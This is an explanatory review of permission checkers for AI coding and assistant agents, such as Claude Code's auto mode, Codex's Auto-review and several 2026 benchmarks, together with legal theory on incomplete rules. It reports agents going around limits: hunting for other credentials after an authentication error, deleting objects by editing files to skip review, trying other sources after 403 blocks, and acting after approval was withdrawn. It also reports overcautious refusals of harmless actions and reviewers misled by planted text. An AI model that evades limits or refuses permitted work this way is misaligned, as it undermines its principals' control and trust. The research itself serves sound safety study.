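OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a counterpart in which a second Codex agent answers most requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as requests to run a command outside the sandbox or to call an external tool that needs approval.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it reads | The user's messages, most tool calls, CLAUDE.md | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
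| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews within a turn |

The Codex reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it seldom does. It could find out who owns a job before approving a command to cancel it, which Claude Code's classifier can't do. The drawback is that it reads text an attacker may have planted, and OpenAI found in its own tests that people could mislead it into approving commands.

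The error rates in the table come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show which checker is better. OpenAI's false-block figure also relies on users' approvals to identify acceptable actions, but Trębacz and colleagues argue that tired users approve things they don't understand.

Auto-review reduces interruptions. In OpenAI's example, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, once for each request. The reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other 3.

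### A test of ordinary, ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks. Yang and colleagues later used the same tasks to test complete written limits. The requests vary in how directly they state the action, how broadly they describe the target, and whether the target is part of a live system.

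The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones, partly because the second step in its order of checks allows file edits without review. The agent used file edits for 93 of the 253 actions, often because the usual command wasn't available. In one group of tasks, a file in the project folder listed the stored objects, and the agent deleted objects by editing that list. Few real storage services work this way, but many teams keep settings for live systems in project files.

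The classifier did little better on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones. Retries after a block inflate the rate for authorised actions somewhat, but there is no sign that the classifier could tell the two kinds apart. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

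Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds to signs of danger instead of checking whether the user authorised the particular target. When a task involved a live system, the classifier blocked more unauthorised actions, but false blocks also rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their answer key also deserves some doubt. They describe it as applying the wording of each request mechanically, but the broadest requests refer to "the stale jobs" without specifying whose, and the key permits only the user's own jobs. Yang and colleagues traced most of the out-of-scope actions they recorded on these tasks to unstated rules. Some of the classifier's misses in April probably also involved unstated rules, and a human reviewer with the same information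 would have missed them too.

This also helps explain why OpenAI's reviewer did well in one test and badly in another. It caught 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases, which involve leaking data, weakening security or doing something irreversible, but approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded. Cancelling a colleague's job looks the same as cancelling one's own, whereas leaking a password looks wrong whoever owns it.

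### Is a separate judge better than the agent?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate checker, rather than the agent, should infer what the user wants. Developers train the agent to finish its task, so it tends to treat a limit as another obstacle. The checker only decides whether an action should run, and it gains nothing when the task succeeds.

DelegationBench gives this argument some support, since all ten models asked less often while working than when judging, though the pressure to finish may not be the cause. Anthropic's experiments with the classifier's input also give it some support. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls. It did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced its judgment. But with only the tool calls, it blocked things that users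 had plainly asked for, so Anthropic let it read the users' messages again.

A judge can be more cautious than an agent and still misread intentions. When Pochampally put the same question to models in five equivalent formats, a single model's rate of choosing to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the scenarios where most of the students would have stopped. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, even the setup that best separated authorised from out-of-scope actions blocked 30% of authorised actions and missed 29% of out-of-scope ones.

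The same kind of model does very well when what the user wants has already been settled. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined the right decision, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. A separate checker therefore helps most when the agent has the information it needs but tends to ignore it. The checker could stop Dana's assistant from deleting a meeting just because that takes fewer steps than moving it, but it couldn't find out that she wants to keep the notes from her one-to-one if she has never written that anywhere it can read.

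## Can an agent tell a refusal from a fault?

When an agent's action fails, what it should do next depends on why. Suppose the booking system returns "permission denied" when Dana's assistant tries to book a room for the one-to-one. The assistant would see the same message whether the facilities manager had barred AI agents from booking rooms or its own login had expired overnight. In the first case, it should stop trying to book a room and tell Dana. In the second, it should renew the login and try again.

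The assistant may go around a deliberate limit if it mistakes the manager's decision for a fault. If it mistakes the expired login for a decision, Dana gets no room for a meeting that nobody objected to. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task. Such an error can come from an expired login or from someone's choice to withhold access, but the agent began searching for other credentials without asking which it was or asking for permission.

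The refusal may also come from a default. A system built on fail-safe defaults denies access to anyone who hasn't been granted it, so the booking system may reject the assistant only because its administrators never thought about agents. In that case, nobody has decided against the booking, and a request for access would probably succeed.

### What a refusal could contain

An agent could act more sensibly if each refusal recorded that it was a decision, who made it, what it covers and how to ask for more. The booking system could return this in a form that software can read, as in this made-up example:

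```json
{
  "result": "refused",
  "basis": "rule",
  "decided_by": "Facilities",
  "covers": "room bookings made by AI agents",
  "ask": "facilities@example.com",
  "retry": false
}
```

If the login had expired, `result` would be `"error"` and `retry` would be `true`. If nobody had granted access, `basis` would be `"default"`.

The `covers` field is the hardest to fill in. Suppose the assistant asks a colleague to book the room instead. If Facilities wants to stop agents from filling up the rooms, this defeats the rule's purpose. If the booking system just needs an employee number for every booking, Facilities would be happy for the colleague to do it. The entry "Room bookings made by AI agents" fits both purposes, so the assistant would still have to guess whether it may ask the colleague.

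When an MCP server refuses an edit with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `files:write` as the required scope, the client can determine exactly which permission to request, but not whether anyone would object to the edit. A harness that hides a forbidden tool from the model avoids the refusal, but the agent can't distinguish a withheld tool from one that never existed.

### Agents that see only error codes

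Many enforced limits come with no explanation. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how coding agents cope with such limits. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, runs the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as building software, under three security policies. The loosest gives the agent full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The strictest, which draws on a US government security standard, makes the agent an ordinary user who can write to only a few folders and reach only 205 listed internet domains.

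Nobody tells the agent about these limits. A request to a blocked website returns error code 403, a write to a protected folder fails with `EROFS` (read-only file system), and an attempt to use administrator powers fails with `EPERM` (operation not permitted). Software can produce the same codes when no policy is involved.

The researchers tested 12 pairs of model and harness and ran every task three times under each policy. Under the strictest policy, every pair completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5. The increase in average cost per task ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167% for Grok 4.5, whose success rate held up partly because of the extra spending.

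Part of the loss has nothing to do with the agents, because the policy made seven tasks impossible. One of them, for example, requires the agent to install a program in a system folder that the policy makes read-only. Without these seven tasks, the losses range from 2.4 to 13.5 points. On the remaining 82, the outcomes changed as follows:

| Outcome | Loosest policy | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
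| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues correctly conclude that agents keep trying instead of giving up, but each of these 82 tasks had a solution that the policy allowed, so continuing was usually right. The breakdown leaves out the seven impossible tasks, on which a good agent would have stopped and reported the conflict.

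The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times under each of these two policies on two of the tasks. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling its tools from source. On one task the workarounds worked, and the success rate held at 84%. On the other, it fell from 90% to 29%, and the failed runs cost about as much as the successful ones.

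In a statistics task, the agents needed an add-on package, and in 31 of 36 runs the main archive for such packages returned a 403. The agents tried other sources until they found the package in one that the policy allowed. The researchers' own reference solution also used an allowed source, so they evidently considered this acceptable. But a real administrator might have blocked the archive to stop agents from installing any new software, and the agent would have received the same 403.

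Boundary-Bench didn't test whether explaining the limits would help. An agent with the list of allowed domains could presumably have gone straight to a permitted source, saving time and money, but it would still have had to compile tools it could no longer install in the usual way. The agents also ran unattended, so they had nobody to ask for an exception.

### What Claude Code and Codex return

Both products treat a checker's refusal differently from an ordinary error. According to OpenAI, after Auto-review denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. A denial therefore rules out the outcome as well as the particular command. The agent still has to judge whether an alternative is safer or just another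 way to reach the same outcome.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives a denial as the result of its tool call, just as it would receive a file's contents or an error message. The denial comes with an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith, which Anthropic explains as finding a safer path without trying to get around the block. In most sessions, the agent also receives the name of the rule the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no written explanation. The agent can tell from the name what the danger is, but not which version of the action would be acceptable.

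A checker can also fail to reach a decision, and the agent then needs different advice. Anthropic's list of Claude Code's error messages distinguishes several such cases:

| What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The classifier judged the action unsafe | Find a safer way or ask the user |
| The classifier's model was overloaded | Try again after a short wait |
| A separate safety filter stopped the classifier's own request | Work on something else, because a retry would fail too |
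| A hook changed the action after the review | Submit the action again for a new review |

An action may not run because a check judged it unsafe or because the check didn't finish. Until version 2.1.225, Claude Code returned the same message whether the action was really blocked or the safety filter had stopped the check, and it counted both towards its limit on repeated denials. When the filter stops the check, it now tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. Codex reports when a review times out and adds that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

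After repeated refusals, Codex ends the agent's turn, while Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may not be there. In March, Anthropic's solution for unattended runs was to end them, but according to its current guide to permission modes, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This is better for a long job in which one minor step was blocked by mistake, but it also gives an agent that is pursuing a forbidden action more chances to attempt it.

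In both products, a user can approve a retry after a denial. In Claude Code, the user picks the action from a list of recent denials, and the harness sends the model a message that it may retry. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Does an explanation help?

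Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They credit the reasons that come with each denial, but they don't compare these denials with ones that give no reason. They also don't define "acceptable", so the figure could include solutions that the user would not have chosen.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *LEANGUARD*. Their system checks each tool call against formal rules, and they tested it on simulated customer-service work with five fairly small Qwen models. One group of agents learned only that a call had not run. Another group was also told which rules the call had failed, any errors in the check itself, and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

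With the fuller message, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, so agents wasted less effort. They recovered from 9.1% of denials, up from 5.5%. Both rates are low, but many of the blocked calls were ones that no agent should have made in any form. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which was not statistically significant, and the largest model did worse with the fuller message.

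Sankar and colleagues also had software look for a permitted version of a refused call. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend another 70, the software can propose 40. It found a permitted change for 88 of 252 denials that were due to a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds, and proved that the rules allowed each one. But somebody has to specify in advance which changes still fit the user's intention, because a smaller donation may be fine but 40 units towards a 70-unit ticket would be useless.

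In *MetaPermit* (2026), an agent that was told which condition its call had failed completed the user's task after half of its denials, more often than when it got a generic message or none. It was still denied at least once more in 56% of cases. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused when its documents didn't contain the answer. Two models reacted to a bare refusal much as they did to an empty list of results, and declined to answer in 79.5% of cases. A one-line explanation raised this to 83.7%. Those refusals concerned missing evidence rather than permission, but they show that an agent can easily mistake an unexplained refusal for an ordinary result.

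*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to write a call again after seeing it fail. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the conversation, regardless of the error message, so a better message would not have removed it. A limit on repeated denials is therefore useful even when the agent isn't trying to get around the rule.

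*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents largely distinguish a stated denial from a fault but sometimes keep trying after an explicit refusal, so explaining a refusal doesn't replace enforcing it.

### Showing the cost of a plan in advance

An agent could avoid some refusals if it knew, before choosing a plan, how much access each one would need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes giving the agent this information through a permissions budget. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each loan draws on the budget, which refills slowly. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would take, and how much is going to permissions it isn't using, which it can return early.

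The price per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g\, w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed permission $g$. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and grows if the agent has made many recent requests. The factor $s$ rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted content, private data and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.

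Suppose an agent that reads untrusted public comments has to repair a public software project. Reading the code uses $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Reading and writing it uses $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$, because writing to a public project also lets the agent send information out. If the agent borrows both permissions for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six minutes at a slightly higher rate and returns everything, it uses 93. It also holds write access for less than a third as long.

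When the system refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget. If the request would complete a forbidden combination, the agent has to drop that plan. If the request exceeds the owner's maximum, only a change of policy would help. If the budget is too low, the system passes the request to the owner, who can approve extra credit. The agent would then know whether to look for another plan and whom to ask.

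Nobody has tested the pricing yet, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. The paper acknowledges that agents might ignore the prices, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. It proposes comparing prices alone with prices backed by an enforced budget, which would show whether the information changes what agents do. The pricing also makes refusals and faults harder to tell apart, because every repeated request raises $h_g$, even if the agent is only retrying after a temporary failure.

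The price depends on how powerful a permission is, not on whether the principal wants the agent to use it. If moving and deleting an event both count as writing, Dana's assistant would see the same price for both.

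## Could a written policy ever be complete?

Dana could add a rule for each problem. A fourth rule could require the assistant to ask before it deletes a one-to-one, and a fifth could protect medical appointments. Legal philosophers and economists have long argued that no such list can cover everything. They were writing about statutes and contracts, but much of their reasoning also applies to policies for agents.

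### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates have only some of a car's features. The wording doesn't settle whether they are similar enough, so whoever applies the rule has to decide. Hart calls this *open texture*. Guidelines for interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words.

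The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that all language is open-textured. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the words in its rules. The question also matters for declared policies, because software can give a word an exact meaning. For example, Dana's assistant is allowed to delete "events that Dana created", and the calendar records which account created each event. If vague words were the only problem, a precise policy language would solve it.

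But Hart also gives a reason that doesn't depend on vague words. People who make rules can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, buses and motorcycles, but never weighed quiet against children's play. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, there is no earlier decision to look up, so somebody has to make one. Similarly, even a model that could read Dana's mind on Wednesday would find no decision about a case she had never considered.

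Giving each word a fixed meaning settles such cases beforehand, but Hart objects that it does so "in the dark". Suppose Dana had entered Tomas's review in the calendar herself because he was travelling. The calendar would record her as the meeting's creator, so her policy would clearly allow the assistant to delete it, even though it is the kind of meeting she wanted to protect.

### Incomplete contracts

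Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies what each party must do in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A complete contract would make a model's behaviour always match its principal's aims, but developers can't write one. Real situations are too varied to list, and human values are hard to translate into a *reward function*, the formula that scores a model's outputs.

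The difficulty with values is less serious for permissions, because a reward function has to score every possible output, while a policy only has to sort actions into allowed and forbidden. Dana can forbid deleting Tomas's events without ranking every way of clearing her Friday, but she can't list every situation in which the assistant might have reason to delete one.

Human contracts have gaps too, but law and custom supply many of the terms the parties left out. A human assistant's contract probably doesn't mention inventing excuses to customers, yet most assistants would know not to. An agent's nearest equivalent is a convention set by the vendor, such as the built-in rules of Claude Code's auto mode. Conventions shorten the policy Dana has to write, but the agent or a permission checker still has to work out how they apply to her request.

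### Permitted, or merely not forbidden?

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Von Wright's *The Analysis of Norms* (1963) gives permission its own symbol and leaves open whether "may" means anything more than "not forbidden". Navarro's *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (2024) refers to the classic distinction between strong and weak permission, citing von Wright as well as Alchourrón and Bulygin's *Normative Systems* (1971). An authority gives a *strong*, or express, permission by stating it or by repealing a ban. An action has *weak*, or tacit, permission if nobody has forbidden it.

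Let $E(a)$ mean that a policy expressly permits action $a$, and $F(a)$ that it forbids it. The policy is silent about $a$ when

$$\neg E(a) \wedge \neg F(a)$$

Dana expressly permitted the assistant to delete her own events. Her rules don't mention emailing the new employee, so that action has only weak permission. The difference matters to an agent that can read the policy, because an express permission is evidence that Dana has thought about this sort of action, while an omission may mean only that she never considered it.

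The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that silence leaves no gap in the law, because whatever the law doesn't prohibit is permitted by definition. Navarro replies that a case can't be decided by definition. If "permitted" means only "not prohibited", then calling an unregulated action permitted just repeats that it isn't prohibited, and gives no one any protection. Judges have a duty to protect people who do unregulated things only if some authority has imposed that duty.

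Software designers can easily impose such a rule. A harness that denies everything unlisted treats every action without $E(a)$ as forbidden, which closes the logical gap by giving every case an answer. But whoever set the default chose that answer, and the principal may want a different one.

Let $A$ be the set of actions that the policy allows, and $W$ the set that Dana would want to allow after thinking about them. The policy can go wrong by allowing actions in $A \setminus W$, which she wouldn't want, or by blocking actions in $W \setminus A$, which she would. If it denies everything unlisted, it can make only the second kind of error about unlisted actions. The list itself can still be wrong, as with Dana's permission to delete the one-to-one. And in a case like the toy car, whether the action belongs in $W$ isn't settled until she makes up her mind.

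### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose Tomas falls ill on Thursday and emails Dana's assistant to ask it to remove the project review he created from everyone's calendar. Dana's policy forbids the assistant from deleting an event that someone else created. She wrote that rule to protect Tomas's meetings from her assistant, but it also stops the assistant from deleting one when Tomas asks. If the assistant follows the rule, people may turn up to a meeting that has no organiser.

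Dana could add an exception for requests from an event's creator. But then anyone who gained access to Tomas's mailbox could delete the meetings he created, and she may not want her assistant to take orders from colleagues at all. She has never had to choose between these risks and an occasional pointless meeting, so the wording of her rule is poor evidence of what she would choose.

An agent's actions are especially hard to foresee because it works out its steps as it goes. A principal who writes the whole policy at the start has to cover steps the agent hasn't chosen yet.

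### Rules about objects, wishes about effects

Dana's rules refer to events, invitations and addresses because software can recognise them, but she cares about who misses a meeting, who finds out and what gets lost. The effects of an action her rules allow can change even if the rules stay the same. Suppose a software update makes the calendar cancel any meeting that a required attendee declines. The rules still allow the assistant to decline any invitation, so it declines the project review, and the software removes the meeting from all seven calendars.

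Zhou and Zhang propose to deal with this using *effect contracts*, which describe what a tool operation may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. The harness could then detect that declining now cancels the meeting, and compare that effect with Dana's ban. But somebody has to update the contract whenever the tool changes. If the contract omits a possible effect, the harness may allow a forbidden action, and if it lists an effect that can't happen, the harness may block useful work. The contract would describe changes to the calendar, but not how a new employee feels about an unexplained cancellation.

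Limits can also disappear between a policy and the software that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the condition for avoiding this as

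$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \mathrm{Permitted}(P)$$

Here $P$ is the policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects that they allow. The function $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's terms. The left-hand side includes sending the summary to Bob, which the policy doesn't permit.

Real products have had similar flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published advisories about security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the user's approval didn't cover. One product, for example, hid some of a command's arguments from the user who approved it. In another case, the user approved a specific version of a plugin, but the product could install a different version from a branch with the same name.

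### Permissions that outlive their reasons

Suppose Dana approves deleting her one-to-one with the new employee on Wednesday, when the calendar entry contains only a time. On Thursday, the employee adds a page of questions to the entry. On Friday morning, the assistant deletes the entry, along with the questions. Dana did approve deleting this event, but she did so because the entry contained nothing she would lose at the time.

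In the other five advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. In one, a script could be rewritten after the user approved running it but before it ran. The advisories don't show how common such failures are, and 13 of the 17 concern a single product, OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents respond to such changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks that involved changing records held by local services. The prompt told them to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind the approval, still held. Partway through, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. These are the numbers of runs in which the agent finished the task without authority:

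| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests. Without a signal, the agents' ordinary tools couldn't reveal the change in 22 of the 36 runs, so the high figures there don't mean that the agents ignored the rule. In the other 14, an agent could have noticed the change by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished without authority in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the status after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5.5.

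An agent that always checks before acting can still act without authority if the facts change after the check. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but then runs the call without checking again. In one set of runs, the owner changed the facts during this pause, when the model could not react, and all 28 affected writes went through without authority.

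Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes that the service itself check authority at the moment it makes the change. It should require at least one complete and current justification, with up-to-date facts and a live approval for this exact action. A single justification $J$ must satisfy every condition $s$, written $\exists J\,\forall s$. A weaker check might accept $\forall s\,\exists J$, which allows different justifications to satisfy different conditions.

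The calendar example shows why the order matters. Suppose Dana approves deleting the original entry. After the employee adds the questions, Dana approves deleting the new version, then withdraws that second approval. Separate checks for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would both pass, because the first approval is still live and the second was for the current version. But no live approval covers the current version, so deleting it is not authorised.

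With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the LangChain setup refused all 28 writes in matched runs. But the guarantee covers only facts the policy declares relevant. If Dana's policy doesn't connect her approval to the entry's notes, adding a page of questions to the notes doesn't invalidate the approval.

### What a proof can establish about a revised policy

If a policy will always need amending, it helps to know that an amendment won't break anything. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language that can check this for permissions with limited uses. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify much of the software that enforces it.

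Making a permission broader can prevent work that the old policy allowed. Suppose one permission lets the assistant delete the customer call once, and a second lets it delete the one-to-one once. The harness checks them in that order and uses up the first one that fits. Dana then broadens the first permission to cover either event. If the assistant deletes the one-to-one first, the harness uses up the broader permission, then blocks the deletion of the customer call because the remaining permission doesn't cover it. The new policy would also let the assistant delete the one-to-one twice, if somebody restored it after the first deletion.

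Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that the old policy $P$ admits is still possible under the new policy $P'$:

$$\mathrm{Adm}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(P')$$

Agenra searches for a way to match each use of an old permission with a use of a new one, however many calls the agent makes, so it doesn't need to try every sequence. In a test with 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these revisions themselves and warn that the set isn't representative of real maintenance. Agenra also certified their translation of a real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised its free-message limit from five to ten.

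Such a certificate doesn't show that the new policy is safe. In another test, an agent had to send the public part of a private report to Alice exactly once. Raising the sending limit from one to two preserved every workflow but also let the agent send a second message with a new approval, which the task was supposed to prevent.

The policy for this small task also had gaps that no certificate would reveal. The original version let the agent send Alice unrelated public text, so Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the message must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. But an attacker's text could also go through that tool, so blocking it required another rule. They acknowledge that the software can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

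They also adapt an older result about digital licences to prove that a harness can't always make the best use of overlapping permissions without knowing the future. Suppose one single-use permission covers events $A$ and $B$, and another covers $A$ and $C$. The agent first asks to delete $A$. If the harness uses up the first permission, it can't later allow $B$, and if it uses up the second, it can't later allow $C$. Either pair of deletions was possible at the start, but the harness had to choose before it knew which pair the agent needed. The proof assumes that the harness can't delay the choice or reassign the permission afterwards. Under that assumption, it proves Hart's point about foresight for this narrow case.

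### Does a policy need to be complete?

Laws and contracts are incomplete too, and people still find them useful. The strongest reply to the argument that gaps are unavoidable is that a policy only has to cover the cases where a mistake would do serious harm, fail safely in the others and be easy to amend.

Hart's own account supports part of this reply. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances change how people judge a killing, and exceptions such as self-defence are easy to state. Where circumstances matter more, lawmakers can set a broad standard, such as "reasonable care", and leave a court to apply it. Similarly, Dana can forbid her assistant to send her passwords to anyone, and have it ask her about less clear cases.

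Dana can cover the harmful cases without foreseeing each one. A rule to ask before permanently deleting anything would have protected the one-to-one, even if she had never thought about it. But the harness would need a way to identify permanent operations, and the rule wouldn't prevent harms that depend on meaning, such as a false excuse in an authorised apology.

A system that fails safely by refusing whenever something has changed will also refuse harmless actions. In one test, Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the exact version of a record. All five models requested two changes to the same record together. The first change created a new version, so the service refused the second, even though the same person had approved both. In a stress test, sixteen workers tried to change one record at the same time. The service accepted one change and refused the other fifteen because their approvals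 now referred to an old version.

Agents can be too cautious as well. In a simpler test, models saw a record of whether an action was still valid and had to commit or abort without checking again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 actions marked invalid, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B committed all 54 harmless actions and 207 of the invalid ones. The test's design partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals, since the model often sought another check, which the test didn't allow. In the service tasks, where it could reread records, it completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed.

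Tying each approval only to the facts that matter can reduce false refusals. In one test, this allowed all nine harmless actions, which a cruder check that reacted to any change in the service would have refused. But somebody has to decide which facts matter. Dana's approval to delete the one-to-one should probably lapse if the employee adds notes, but not if the meeting moves to another room. Yet if the room change means that a senior manager can now attend, Dana might want to reconsider.

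Quick amendment works better for some mistakes than for others. Agenra takes about a tenth of a second to check a revision, so the software needn't delay the fix. But somebody first has to notice the mistake, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people may not notice when a system allows too much. Dana might not learn that the assistant deleted her one-to-one until she looks for the notes, and amending the rule then won't restore them.
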